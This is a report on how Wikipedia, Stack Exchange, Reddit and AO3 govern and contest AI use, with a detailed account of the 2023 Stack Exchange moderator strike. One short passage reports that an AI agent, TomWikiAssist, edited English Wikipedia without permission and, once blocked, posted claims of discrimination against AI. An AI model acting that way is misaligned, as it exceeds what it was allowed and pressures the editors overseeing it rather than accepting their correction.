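# How volunteer knowledge communities refuse AI, and who gets to decide

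## The communities and how they make decisions

Volunteer knowledge communities are websites whose content unpaid people write, check and organise. The best known is Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that anyone can edit. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the largest of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers. Reddit hosts discussion forums on almost any subject. Archive of Our Own (AO3) hosts fan fiction, stories that fans write about characters from existing books, films and shows. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system trained on text to produce text. People could now fill these sites with fluent writing almost effortlessly, and AI developers wanted the sites' archives as training material. Many volunteers objected, and some communities refused. A refusal is a community's decision, by rule or by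 collective action, not to accept a given use of AI.

The power to refuse AI depends a good deal on ownership. Contributors write, edit, answer and post. Some are also moderators, volunteers with extra powers to remove content and block users. The host is the company or nonprofit that owns and runs the site, pays for the servers and answers for it in court. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025), a study of the 2023 Stack Exchange strike, describes hosts and communities as mutually dependent yet prone to conflict. It cites an estimate that Reddit's moderators did at least $3.4 million worth of work in 2020, at the median wage for comparable services. The host gets this labour free, while the volunteers get a site they do not have to pay for and usually some power over its rules.

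### Who makes the rules

English Wikipedia's editors settle most questions by consensus. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, consensus depends on the quality of the arguments, read in the light of existing policy, and requires neither a vote nor unanimity. A well-argued minority can therefore prevail, and "I just don't like it" usually carries no weight. Most consensus is silent, meaning that somebody changes a page, nobody objects, and the change stands. For a contested question, such as a site-wide rule on AI, an editor can open a request for comment (RfC), a public discussion of a proposed rule. At the end, an editor who took no part reads the discussion and judges whether there is consensus. RfCs have no fixed minimum duration, according to Wikipedia's guide to closing discussions, but editors seldom ask for a formal closure in the first week.

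The English Wikipedia has about 800 administrators, the closest thing Wikipedia has to moderators. They can delete pages and block users, but they do not rule on what an article should contain. An Arbitration Committee of editors issues binding decisions on conduct and on how to interpret policy, but it cannot change policy. Each language edition governs itself. The Ukrainian edition, for instance, adopted a guideline against LLM-written articles in May 2026, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026).

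The Wikimedia Foundation, an American nonprofit, hosts every edition. Under its *Terms of Use*, it takes no editorial role. But its board's decisions take precedence over any consensus among editors, who may complain in writing if they think the board has broken the Foundation's own policies. According to Wikipedia's consensus FAQ, an editor wrote into the policy in January 2007 that editors cannot overrule the Foundation on matters like server load, software and legal issues. This limit is awkward to apply to AI. Editors decide whether an article may contain machine-written text, because that is a question about content. Whether a machine-written summary appears above the article looks more like a question about software, where the Foundation has the stronger formal claim.

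Editors have a non-binding say in who sits on the Foundation's board. *The election that isn't* (Kolbe, Soni and HaeB, 2025), published in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, *The Signpost*, reports that the board fills five of the twelve seats itself and reserves one for the co-founder Jimmy Wales. The community votes on the other six, but its votes are officially recommendations. In October 2025, five days before voting was due to start, the board removed two of the six shortlisted candidates from the ballot. More than 200 people and 20 Wikimedia groups signed petitions in support of one or both. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German chapter, suggested that the Foundation stop using the word "election".

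Stack Exchange contributors gain powers as they earn reputation points, which come from other users' votes on their questions and answers. They can flag and edit posts at first, and later close or delete them jointly with others. Contributors also elect a small number of moderators, who can act alone in difficult cases. Each of the network's 173 sites has its own rules under a common code of conduct, and people debate policy on a separate site, Meta Stack Exchange. The company that hosts the network, Stack Exchange, Inc., employs community managers to relay concerns between the company and contributors, but it is not obliged to act on them. Wu and colleagues call this arrangement comparatively participatory, but they found that the lack of a formal shared process for changing how the network is governed was a central grievance in the strike.

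Reddit is divided into subreddits, forums that each have their own topic, rules and volunteer moderators. A subreddit's founder becomes its first moderator. As Wu and colleagues note, existing moderators or the company's staff appoint later ones, so ordinary members have no guaranteed vote on who moderates them. Reddit, Inc., whose shares have traded on the New York Stock Exchange since March 2024, sets site-wide rules and can remove moderators. The company has mostly let subreddits make their own rules on AI-generated content, meaning text or images that an AI system made and somebody posted. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *AI Rules?*, collected the rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits. Among English-language subreddits present in both July 2023 and November 2024, the share with a rule on AI more than doubled, but only to 1.2%. Such rules were far more common in large subreddits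 (17% of the biggest 1% had one) and in those about art or celebrities, and less common in those for social support. A low overall figure is to be expected when thousands of small groups each decide for themselves and many have never faced the problem.

AO3's host, the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), is itself a volunteer body, an American nonprofit funded by donors and governed by a board of seven directors. Anyone who gives US$10 or more in a single donation can become a member and vote for the board (OTW, 2023), but having an AO3 account does not make someone a member. The electorate is much smaller than the user base. Fanlore's *Organization for Transformative Works/Board of Directors*, an entry in the OTW's own wiki of fan history, gives at least 15,810 paying members for 2021, while AO3 had more than 11 million registered users by 2026. Candidates must already have served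 a term on one of the organisation's committees, and few come forward. OTW (2026) scheduled an election for August to fill four seats, but only three people stood, according to its *Candidates Announcement* (2026), so there was no vote.

AO3's *Terms of Service* give contributors a different sort of protection, against sudden rule changes. The OTW can change the terms only by publishing the proposal on the site, taking public comments for at least two weeks, and then putting it to a vote of the board. The comments do not bind the board.

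### Terms of publication

The sites also differ in the rights contributors grant when they publish. Wikipedia and Stack Exchange put contributions under an open licence, which lets anyone reuse a work on stated conditions without asking. Their licence, CC BY-SA, comes from the nonprofit Creative Commons and mainly requires reusers to credit the source and release any adapted version on the same terms. Creative Commons' *Wikipedia Moves to CC 4.0 Licenses* (2023) announced that Wikipedia had adopted the latest version after wide discussion among editors. The Wikimedia Foundation's *License information* page invites people to copy, remix and use the material for any purpose, including commercial ones, in perpetuity, so an editor cannot later withdraw the text.

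Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts but grant the company a permanent licence, which it can pass on to other firms. AO3's writers also keep ownership, but they grant the OTW a much narrower permission to copy and display their work, which ends within a reasonable time after the work is removed. AO3's terms also forbid scraping, or using a program to copy the site's content in bulk, in order to commercialise that content.

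| Community | Who makes the rules | Who can overrule them | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Editors, by consensus, often through an RfC | Wikimedia Foundation (nonprofit); Arbitration Committee within its scope | CC BY-SA, open to everyone |
| Stack Exchange | Contributors and elected moderators, site by site | Stack Exchange, Inc. (company) | CC BY-SA, open to everyone |
| Reddit | Moderators of each subreddit | Reddit, Inc. (listed company) | User keeps copyright; permanent licence to Reddit |
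| AO3 | OTW board, after public comment | Paying members, by electing a different board | Writer keeps copyright; licence to the OTW ends after removal |

### Four uses of AI

Volunteers have fought at least four different uses of AI, and a community that can stop one of them may be unable to stop another.

Members post AI-generated content, such as a ChatGPT answer on Stack Overflow or a chatbot-written story on a fan fiction site. Whoever makes the site's rules clearly has the power to regulate this material, if they can recognise it, but not all communities have wanted to ban it. OTW told AO3's users in a 2023 statement, *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, that its terms did not prohibit such works and that preserving them was part of its mission. Many of the fans who commented were dismayed.

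Volunteers' formal powers are weakest when the host, which controls the software, adds AI features. In June 2025, for example, the Wikimedia Foundation set out to test machine-written summaries of Wikipedia articles.

Outsiders train models on the archive. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies large parts of the web and gives the copies away, had collected AO3's pages, and AI developers trained on its data. The OTW asked it to stop in December 2022 but could do nothing about existing copies. When outsiders train on an archive, its host may side with the volunteers or may be the one selling the data.

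Outsiders send in AI accounts to post or edit. These accounts may act as ordinary members, with or without a person checking each step. According to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026), English Wikipedia blocked one such agent, TomWikiAssist, for editing without permission, and the agent then began publishing posts alleging discrimination against AI.

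### Voice, exit and loyalty

Volunteers have only a few ways to respond to a decision they dislike, and the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of them in 1970. Suppose an amateur choir's new director picks music the singers hate. A singer can complain at rehearsal, which Hirschman calls voice, or join another choir, which he calls exit. Someone who has sung there for twenty years will probably complain for a whole season before leaving, because of the attachment Hirschman calls loyalty. Loyalty gives the director time to fix the problem, but it runs out if the director ignores the complaints.

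A threat to leave carries weight only if there is somewhere to go. In a town with one choir, the director can ignore singers who threaten to quit. Wu and colleagues describe exit as "credible" when contributors have a working alternative where they can carry on what they were doing. Singers who stay in the choir but refuse to perform at the Christmas concert are on strike, which Hirschman placed on the border between voice and exit. Neither leaving nor striking obliges the director to listen. The researchers Seth Frey and Nathan Schneider have developed the idea of binding voice, a say that the host must act on, for online platforms.

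### Consent and legitimacy

Many of the disputes are about whether volunteers agreed to how their work was used. Agreement counts for more when it meets certain conditions, which are roughly the same in medical ethics and European data protection law. Consent should be informed, meaning that the person knows what the use is. It should be specific, since a patient who agrees to a blood test has not agreed to a study of their DNA. It should be free, so that the person can refuse without losing something they can hardly do without. The person should also be able to withdraw it, at least for future uses.

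These conditions are demanding, and people disagree about how far a website must meet them. The OTW's legal committee told the US Copyright Office that users should be able to opt out of AI training sets. One commenter on the OTW statement replied that opting out puts the whole burden on writers, many of whom have died or do not know their work is being used, and that only asking them in advance would be acceptable. The objection is about being informed, since people can opt out only if they know about the use.

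Consent belongs to individuals, and a community of thousands will almost never get it from everyone. So communities also need legitimacy, the quality of a decision that gives those affected reason to accept it even when they disagree. A decision can be legitimate because the procedure was fair, meaning that the people affected had notice and a chance to be heard, and whoever decided had the authority to do so. It can also be legitimate because the results are good. A decision can easily have one kind of legitimacy without the other. A host that adds a useful feature without asking anyone can defend the results but will struggle to defend the procedure, while forty editors who follow every rule and ban a tool that millions of readers would have liked have a fair procedure but a weak case on results.

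### Main events, December 2022 to late 2026

- December 2022: Stack Overflow bans answers written with ChatGPT.
- December 2022: The OTW asks Common Crawl to stop scraping AO3.
- 29–30 May 2023: Stack Exchange, Inc. privately asks moderators to stop flagging AI-generated content, then publishes a policy that conflicts with the private one.
- 5 June 2023: Stack Exchange moderators and contributors go on strike.
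- 12 June 2023: Thousands of subreddits close to visitors in protest at Reddit's new charges for access to its data.
- August 2023: The Stack Exchange strike ends.
- 2023: English Wikipedia editors found WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and remove poor AI-generated text.
- February 2024: Reddit announces a deal that lets Google train AI on its content.
- May 2024: Stack Overflow announces a partnership with OpenAI, and some contributors delete or deface their answers.
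- April 2025: Moderators of the subreddit r/changemyview reveal that University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments there without telling members.
- April 2025: Fans discover a dataset of about 12.6 million AO3 works on the AI platform Hugging Face, and the OTW demands its removal.
- June 2025: The Wikimedia Foundation halts its AI summaries after editors object.
- August 2025: English Wikipedia adopts a policy for the speedy deletion of suspected LLM-written articles.
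- March 2026: English Wikipedia prohibits using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content, with exceptions for copyediting and translation.
- Spring 2026: English Wikipedia blocks the AI agent TomWikiAssist.
- May 2026: Ukrainian Wikipedia adopts a similar prohibition.
- 24 September 2026: English Wikipedia switches on a warning for editors who paste in text bearing a chatbot's hidden markers; the other language editions follow on 8 October.

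## Main views on who should decide about AI

People who argue about AI in these communities tend to give one of four answers about who should decide: the contributors, the host, the public that uses the site, or each author for their own work. Each answer rests on a different idea of what entitles a person to a say, but few people give the same answer in every case. For example, someone may want editors to decide what goes into an encyclopedia article and still think that only the writer of a story can agree to its use in AI training.

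### Contributors should decide

In the debates around the 2023 Stack Exchange strike, which Wu and colleagues studied, one contributor wrote, "We're more than just a focus group though; we're stakeholders." A company can ignore what a focus group tells it, but the contributor claimed a say in the decision itself, based on years of unpaid work that the network could not run without.

Volunteers' work supports their claim to decide about AI on grounds of fairness and knowledge. If a host lets in machine-written answers that are often wrong, volunteers have to find and remove them, which one moderator described as sorting out the junk. Volunteers' knowledge matters because readers of Stack Overflow find good answers through other users' votes, and AI-generated answers undermined those votes. The company itself said on a June 2023 help page, which a former employee reproduced in *Why I'm signing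 the Stack Overflow strike letter*, that the answers were convincing enough for voters to miss severe errors. People who know the subject are more likely to catch such errors. Contributors doubted that the company's staff could, and some told Wu and colleagues that certain of its user-experience researchers had never used the site.

The best evidence that such people govern well comes from forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. Many economists had assumed that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a private owner or a government takes charge. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues collected case studies of shared resources that had lasted, some for centuries, and of others that had collapsed. Ostrom found no specific rules common to the resources that lasted, so she looked for more general patterns, and in 1990 she published eight "design principles". The third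 is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Her chapter in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009) gives two reasons: local people notice changes in conditions that distant officials often miss, and local people can write rules that they consider fair. Of 33 later studies that tested the principles, 24 supported them moderately or strongly. That tally covers the principles as a set, so it is weaker evidence for participation in particular.

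Ostrom's work also answers the objection that contributors do not own the site. She and Edella Schlager divided property into five rights: to enter, to harvest, to manage, to exclude others and to sell. Schlager found that inshore fishers could organise themselves if they had the rights to enter, harvest and manage. The right to exclude others helped them further, but the right to sell mattered much less than economists had claimed. Wikipedia's editors are in a similar position because they manage the content but cannot sell the site. The comparison is limited because reading does not use up articles the way fishing uses up fish. However, volunteers have limited time for checking, and AI-generated text can use up a lot of it.

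Most online communities have no means for members to take part in decisions. Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, calls this implicit feudalism, in which software and habit give whoever starts a group nearly absolute power over it, usually under a platform company that has the same power over everyone. Reddit's subreddits are a clear example. Schneider's *Implicit Feudalism* (2021) compares online groups unfavourably with his mother's garden club, which has eight pages of bylaws to consult whenever members disagree. Wikipedia is a partial exception, which took extensive planning and custom software to achieve.

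*Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) distinguishes affective voice, which tries to move or persuade the people in power, from effective voice, which produces a binding result through a transparent process. A debate is affective voice, while a vote is effective voice, which this report calls binding voice. Online platforms give members many ways to complain but very few ways to decide. As a remedy, Frey and Schneider suggest that members should be able to elect and remove administrators, that the rules should bind administrators too, and that a petition with enough signatures should oblige the host to act. They also suggest that a group that reaches a certain size should have to hold a referendum on how it governs itself. Wu and colleagues apply the idea to Stack Exchange. They think a community representative on the company's board, with a veto over changes to network-wide moderation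 policy, could have forced the company to take contributors' needs into account.

Hosts might also gain from giving members real influence, which in Hirschman's account strengthens loyalty. Frey and Schneider add that leaving an online community is harder than it looks, because members leave their friends and past work behind. Members who cannot easily leave need a vote more than those who can.

Contributors have differing interests, which is the hardest problem for anyone who wants them to decide. Ostrom warned that where a local elite makes most of the decisions, the rules will mainly benefit that elite. One blogger took the company's side in *I Have No Sympathy For The Stack Overflow Moderator Strike* (2023), accusing the moderators of running the site "like a private club" that drove newcomers away. The concept of implicit feudalism applies to volunteer administrators as well as companies,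 so it is also a criticism of powerful moderators. The research leans towards established members too, since 13 of the 14 people Wu and colleagues interviewed had been active on Stack Exchange for at least five years. Elections and open discussions reduce the problem, but they include only existing members who take part.

### The host should decide

Some people think the host should have the last word on AI because authority should go with responsibility. The host bears the legal and financial risk, even for decisions the community makes by vote.

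Some hosts reached this position after letting users govern. LambdaMOO was a text-only virtual world that ran on a computer at Xerox PARC, a corporate research centre. After a series of crises over members' behaviour, its administrators let users make and enforce rules by petition. In 1996 they took back a veto. As Schneider recounts in *Governable Spaces* (2024), they explained that the world ran on one real machine, subject to real laws, and that somebody would always be responsible for how people used it. Hobbyists who ran earlier bulletin boards on computers at home had the same worry. Even *The Anarchist's Guide to the BBS* warned that they might be liable for anything that happened on their boards.

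The host also has to keep the site funded. Stack Exchange, Inc. laid off about 10% of its workforce in May 2023, while new contributions to Stack Overflow were falling sharply. Its chief executive wrote that roughly another 10% of the company was working on generative AI features, which might increase activity on the public sites and add value for paying customers. The former employee who quoted this in *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* thought the plan was misguided. He and other critics could be right, but they are not responsible for paying the staff. If a community votes against every new source of income and the host goes bankrupt, the site may close.

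Hosts can also protect people from moderators. When the company restricted suspensions for AI-generated content in 2023, it argued that it could not confirm that moderators' ways of spotting such content worked. It also suspected that their guesses had been biased for or against residents of particular countries. Moderators disputed the company's account. But a moderator could suspend a new user for sounding like a chatbot when that person simply writes stiff, formal English as a second language. A new user has no reputation on the site and probably no friends there, so an appeal to somebody above the moderators may be the only protection available. AO3's host similarly defended an unpopular minority when it declined to ban AI-written stories.

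Self-government may also fail because few people want to take part. Frey and Schneider, who favour binding votes, describe a 2009 Facebook vote on a change to its policies. The result would have been binding if 30% of active users, about 60 million people, had voted. About 600,000 did, or roughly 0.3%, so the company made the decision. Frey and Schneider leave the cause of the low turnout open, since users may not have known about the vote or may have disliked both options. A supporter of host control can reasonably ask who should decide when almost nobody votes, and why a tiny, self-selected electorate would be more legitimate than an accountable company.

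The lease example also shows the weak point in this argument. The flatmate who signed can forbid candles but has no special right to choose what everyone eats. Similarly, legal risk can justify a veto over unlawful content, but it is a poor reason to let a company decide whether a programming answer is good enough. Mistakes also affect people other than the host, since moderators do the extra work and contributors see their site get worse. If authority should go to those who bear the consequences, moderators and contributors are entitled to a share of it. Whoever owns the hardware can still share power. Schneider describes OneNet, a network of bulletin boards with a constitution and a board, whose members voted its founder out of power.

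Hosts also may not know or want what is best for the site. Wu and colleagues point out that companies face short-term pressures that can conflict with a community's long-term interests. Ostrom similarly criticized theorists who wanted governments to run forests and fisheries, because they often took for granted that regulators understood the resource and would act in the public interest.

### Readers and would-be contributors should count most

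One view is that if a site exists to benefit the public, a decision about AI should depend on its effects on all the site's visitors and on people who would like to contribute but do not. The volunteers' burden still counts, but as one consideration among others. Stack Exchange gets more than 100 million visitors a month, whereas the 15 threads about the strike and related policies that Wu and colleagues analysed contained 2,070 messages.

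The Wikimedia Foundation argued along these lines for its AI summaries. Its project page, MediaWiki's *Simple Article Summaries*, says that much of Wikipedia's content is long and written well above the average adult's reading level, and that readers need a quick overview they can understand. Volunteers have tried to write simpler versions by hand in the Simple English Wikipedia and in Txikipedia, a Basque edition for children, but such projects exist in only a few languages and have been hard to expand. Editors also have to rewrite what they have already written, which the Foundation says can feel very repetitive. Outside the Foundation, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Wikipedia's Writing* reported tests in which the main English edition was too difficult for most readers and even the Simple English one fell short.

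If this is right, turning down machine-written summaries mainly disadvantages people who take no part in the discussion. Someone with average reading skills who gives up on the article about dopamine will not open an RfC about it, and the editors who do take part can all read the article as it stands.

Refusing AI may also leave readers without articles that nobody has time to write. On 6 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, the veteran Wikipedia editor Richard Knipel posted an article, "Artwork title", that he had begun with a ChatGPT draft. He disclosed this in his edit summary and promised to modify the text extensively. Knipel told Stephen Harrison, who reported the experiment in *Slate* in January 2023, that he had been thinking of writing the article for a couple of years and that the chatbot was mostly useful for overcoming writer's block. Andrew Lih, an editor since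 2003, thought that Wikipedians had plenty of motivation but too little time. He suggested that a poor draft could help if it was not completely wrong, because it would give people something to correct.

Knipel and Lih thought they were defending the way Wikipedia had always worked. Editors post imperfect text and others improve it, so Knipel saw no "original sin" in a first draft from a machine. Wikipedia had also accepted machine-made articles long before ChatGPT. In 2002 a contributor used a program to generate pages on American cities from census data. Other users complained about the robotic prose, but the pages gave later editors somewhere to start. Harrison reported that some long-time contributors worried Wikipedia was losing its bold spirit and developing a "knee-jerk resistance to change". Lih was glad that Wikipedians had united to protect reliability, but he thought this had also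 led them away from experimenting.

Neither man wanted unchecked AI text. Lih kept his drafts off the public site, labelled them and recorded the instructions he had given the chatbot. He also found it had invented its sources, including articles in *Forbes* and the *Guardian*. This was the first public version of ChatGPT, so the invented articles are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They do show why readers may struggle to judge a machine's work, since a fluent paragraph with false references looks fine to anyone who does not check them.

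It is hard to say who can speak for readers, because they have no forum or representatives and almost everyone in the dispute claims to be on their side. The Foundation wanted to test AI summaries for readers' benefit. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* objected that the test would do "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers". Surveys could help, and in one of the Foundation's small trials about three quarters of 101 responses rated a summary useful. But readers can find a summary useful and still be misled by it. Somebody has to weigh what readers like against accuracy, and that person will usually be a contributor or an employee of the host.

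### Each author should decide

Some contributors think a work belongs to its author in a way that neither a host's contract with an AI company nor a majority of the author's fellow volunteers can override. They see permission to train AI on a work as similar to the film rights to a story. A literary magazine's editors can vote on which stories to print, but they cannot vote to sell the film rights to one, because those rights belong to the writer unless the writer has signed them away.

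The view that each contributor must consent differs from the claim that contributors should govern the site together. A community can legitimately bind people who voted the other way when the subject is something they share, such as the standard for a good answer. But a piece of writing does not become shared in that sense just by appearing on a shared site. Consent belongs to individuals, so if 90% vote in favour of training, only those voters have given permission.

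Authors who give their work away may still attach conditions. Several Stack Exchange contributors complained that AI developers had taken their text without giving the credit that its open licence requires. One told Wu and colleagues that after 15 years of supplying data, "we are not even mentioned". Another accepted that corporations would benefit from the work, but only with attribution. The company could not settle this complaint by consulting the community, because the credit was owed to the individuals who wrote the answers. Fan writers have raised a similar objection to scraping.

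At present, authors have little of this control. Wu and colleagues observe that dataset compilers and hosting platforms such as Hugging Face mostly decide how training datasets are used, often without hearing from the people who wrote the contents. Codidact, a smaller question-and-answer site to which some Stack Exchange contributors moved, tries to give authors more control. Its users told Wu and colleagues that it gives them full rights over their content and posts instructions on what AI companies' programs may not copy, though one acknowledged that only ethical companies obey these instructions.

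If each author could decide how their work is used, some would gladly let it improve an AI system. When Stack Exchange, Inc. stopped publishing free bulk copies of the network's content in 2023, many contributors were outraged because they wanted researchers and others to be able to use their work. A community that banned all AI use would override willing authors, just as a host overrides unwilling ones when it sells their posts. People who think authors should decide therefore object to both the ban and the sale.

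Their most serious difficulty is text written by many people. A long Wikipedia article may contain sentences by hundreds of editors, some of whom have rewritten each other's words. If each has a veto, one editor can block a use that all the others want, and removing only that editor's contributions may be impossible. Ostrom found the same problem in communities that could change their rules only by unanimous agreement. Reaching agreement took so much effort that it kept them from searching for better rules.

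Wu and colleagues propose a compromise for Stack Exchange: a board of users, moderators and company staff that would review AI companies' uses of the data and give permission where necessary, much as a university's ethics board reviews experiments. This would be workable, but anyone who insists on individual consent would have to reject it, because the board would be consenting on other people's behalf. The idea that authors should decide fits best on AO3, where most stories have one writer, and worst on Wikipedia. Stack Exchange is somewhere in between, because each answer carries its author's name but other people can edit it.

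### Where the four views part

When people have different uses of AI in mind, their views conflict less than they seem to. An author's right over a story does not oblige a site to publish it, and skill at spotting bad answers does not give a moderator the authority to license other people's work. The remaining disagreements concern eight questions, most of which are partly factual and partly moral.

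1. **Was the Stack Exchange strike about AI, or about the company overruling its volunteers?** If it was mainly about being overruled, binding voice might have prevented it, and a better AI policy imposed in the same way might not have.
2. **Does AI-written text do enough harm to justify Wikipedia's ban?** Evidence can show how many errors it brings in and how long they take to fix. It cannot settle how much of the volunteers' time an extra article is worth.
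3. **May a host add AI features without the volunteers' agreement?** The answer depends mainly on how much authority legal and financial responsibility gives the host.
4. **Does publishing online imply consent to AI training?** Defenders of open licences can point to terms that authors accepted. Those who put the author first will ask what the author could have known at the time.
5. **What do outsiders owe a community before they bring in an experiment or an AI agent?** Permission from the host, the moderators or every member affected would satisfy different people.
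6. **Who speaks for the community?** Long-serving contributors dominate the discussions, while newcomers and readers are mostly absent from them.
7. **Does refusal change what happens?** A right to refuse is worth much less if hosts and AI developers can carry on regardless.
8. **What would it take to align an AI system with a community?** A developer would have to choose whose preferences to count and how to combine them, and each of the four views implies a different choice.

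## Was the Stack Exchange strike about AI or about being overruled?

Stack Overflow's moderators banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, soon after the chatbot's release. They called the ban temporary, but it was still in force on 29 July 2026. By then Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) banned all generative AI everywhere on the site except in users' descriptions of themselves, even in posts that would otherwise be acceptable. The ban was popular with contributors, whose votes had given the announcement a score of +3,677 when DevClass reported on the strike in June 2023.

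At first the company backed the moderators. Its help pages explained why ChatGPT answers were unwelcome, it let moderators suspend offenders for up to 30 days without warning, and it made new users wait 30 minutes between posts instead of three. But it decided against a network-wide ban, so each site chose its own rule.

On Monday 29 May 2023, a public holiday in the United States, staff posted new instructions in a private forum for moderators. Moderators could now treat a post as AI-generated only if its author freely admitted it, though text obviously copied from a chatbot, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff date, counted as an admission. They had to ignore or decline reports based on detection software or intuition, and they could not press users to confess. They could still suspend somebody for repeatedly posting bad answers, as long as the suspension was not about AI. In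 the same text, which Stack Exchange (2023) made public only in late July, staff conceded that this left enforcement "in pretty rough shape".

The next day, the company published a version that differed from the private one, which moderators were not allowed to share. The public version described a "very strict standard of evidence" for suspensions but omitted that moderators would effectively need a confession. Zoe, a Stack Overflow moderator based in Norway, told DevClass that it glossed over the order to stop suspending people for suspected AI use. An ordinary contributor could easily have concluded that the ban stood and that moderators would be more careful, when in fact they could hardly enforce it.

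### Were moderators suspending the wrong people?

The company had a serious reason for stepping in. Some people were using AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. When staff had tested these on Stack Exchange posts older than ChatGPT, the detectors wrongly attributed 32% of the posts to AI, give or take six points. Requiring several detectors to agree lowered the error rate to about 12%, which staff still considered far too high. They also cited outside research in which detectors misjudged between 45% and 80% of writing by non-native English speakers.

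Staff had no record of users' native languages, so they compared countries. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of activity would predict. The figure was 2.7 for Bangladesh, 1.75 for India and 0.6 for the United States. Staff took this as strong evidence of bias, which they blamed on the software and not on the moderators' intentions. But when Stack Exchange released the figures, one commenter replied that people in some countries may simply have used ChatGPT more. That seems quite likely, since people who find it hard to write in English have more to gain from a chatbot.

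The moderators' main reply was that they already knew the detectors were bad. Zoe told DevClass that most of their methods did not use detectors "precisely because they're unreliable". They relied mainly on patterns in users' behavior, along with other signs. She said they had asked the company for data connecting the detectors' errors to actual suspensions and had received none. Staff responded that people had learned what ChatGPT "sounds like" partly from the detectors, so their instincts might be wrong in the same ways. That is possible, but testing detectors does not measure how often experienced moderators were wrong.

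In *GPT on the platform* (June 2023), Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice-president of community, compared suspensions with the estimated number of ChatGPT answers. Before the ban, about 0.4% of people who posted three or more answers in a week were suspended within the next three weeks. Once moderators could suspend for a first offence, the figure rose to 6.6%. If everyone suspended had been posting ChatGPT answers, he argued, Stack Overflow should have been getting at least 330 a week, but staff estimated fewer than 100.

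They based their estimate on the drafts that the site's software saves whenever someone pauses while typing. A person who pastes in a finished answer leaves few drafts. Plenty of honest users also leave few, but an unusual rise in such answers roughly indicates how much pasting is going on. By this measure, AI answers had fallen steeply since the winter, but suspensions had not. The number of frequent answerers had dropped by 42% since ChatGPT's release, although there were still plenty of questions to answer. Beaudette suspected that wrongful suspensions were part of the reason.

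The argument is ingenious, but it depends heavily on the drafts. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer and spends ten minutes rewording it may look like an ordinary writer, and users had good reason to do this once they knew pasting could get them suspended. Beaudette accepted that a change in behaviour could have hidden some AI use but thought the evidence for such a change was weak. More importantly, Beaudette acknowledged that staff could not list confirmed mistakes, because they had no reliable way to recognise AI text either.

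So neither side could say how many suspensions were wrong, and they disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Staff thought nobody should lose an account on evidence a second person could not check. When a user appealed, staff could verify almost every other kind of suspension, but often not these. Moderators were more worried about plausible, incorrect answers that nobody would be allowed to remove. Both concerns were reasonable, and staff and moderators could have discussed them before the policy took effect.

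### Nine weeks on strike

Moderators began planning a strike in a private Discord chat server. On 5 June they published an open letter and stopped work, and ordinary contributors joined by not asking, answering or voting. By Zoe's count, 15 of Stack Overflow's 24 active moderators took part. Charcoal, a volunteer group that fights spam across the network, switched off its detection tool, SmokeDetector. Mithical, a moderator who helped write the letter, said spam now often stayed up for half an hour or more, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*.

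The strikers were a minority of moderators. By 9 June, more than 1,100 people had signed the letter, including 127 of the network's 538 moderators. The company told Gizmodo that 11% of moderators were on strike (*Stack Overflow Moderators Stop Work in Protest of Lax AI-Generated Content Guidelines*), and later put the share at 22%. But the strikers were concentrated where they could do the most damage. A moderator told Wu and colleagues that a small site could manage for five days without moderators, but Stack Overflow's queues would fill up immediately. According to a striking moderator's comment in *Why has only a minority of SE moderators indicated their support* (2023), the company asked for negotiations after the strike reached the press.

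The strikers elected three negotiators to meet three members of staff, again on a private Discord server, so that the company would not control the meeting place. The two sides announced an agreement on 2 August. Its main terms were:

- Moderators could again remove posts as AI-generated, on the basis of one strong sign or several weaker ones. The list of signs stayed secret, at the moderators' request, so that users could not learn to avoid them.
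- The company would give moderators at least seven business days to comment on any binding policy for the whole network, and would then publish the policy.
- Staff could not order moderators to act against users without a public policy that supported the action.
- The company would go on providing the network's data free of charge.
- Moderators could vote on whether the company had broken its formal agreement with them. If at least 20% of them voted and 90% of those voters found a violation, the company would have to reverse what it had done and apologise. Both percentages were provisional.

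The company also gained the right to ask moderators to justify a suspension when a user appealed, which staff had previously avoided doing, and staff would test how well moderators could recognise AI text. In a Stack Exchange post on the interim policy, Beaudette withdrew the May instructions as "obviously flawed in a number of ways" and apologised to moderators who had read them as an accusation of racism. In polls on Discord, moderators voted 50 to 0 to end the strike and the wider community voted 130 to 7. The organisers called it off on 7 August.

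### The quarrel before ChatGPT

Many strikers traced the conflict back to what they call the "Monica incident". On 27 September 2019 the company removed Monica Cellio, a well-known volunteer, from all moderator positions without warning. A few days later an employee told *The Register* that Cellio had violated the code of conduct. The chief technology officer apologised, and in December the company and Cellio reached a legal agreement that essentially stopped both from discussing the matter.

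Several moderators resigned. One of them, George Stocker, complained that the company no longer knew how to talk with its community and that it decided unilaterally whether to remove moderators (Dice, 2019). Contributors were also objecting to a change to the licence on their posts. *Firing mods and forced relicensing* (2019), a contributor's post on the network's policy site, raised both grievances together.

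*I am going on strike as a Stack Overflow moderator*, a statement dated 24 February 2020, announced a stoppage by moderators, Charcoal and two other volunteer groups to show the company how much it depended on unpaid work. The strike never took place. *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter*, by a former employee, gives much of the credit to Teresa Dietrich, the new head of product and community, who had published a conciliatory announcement on 19 February. The company and the moderators then agreed on changes meant to prevent mass resignations. The moderators had complained, among other things, that they suddenly had to enforce rules nobody had consulted them about.

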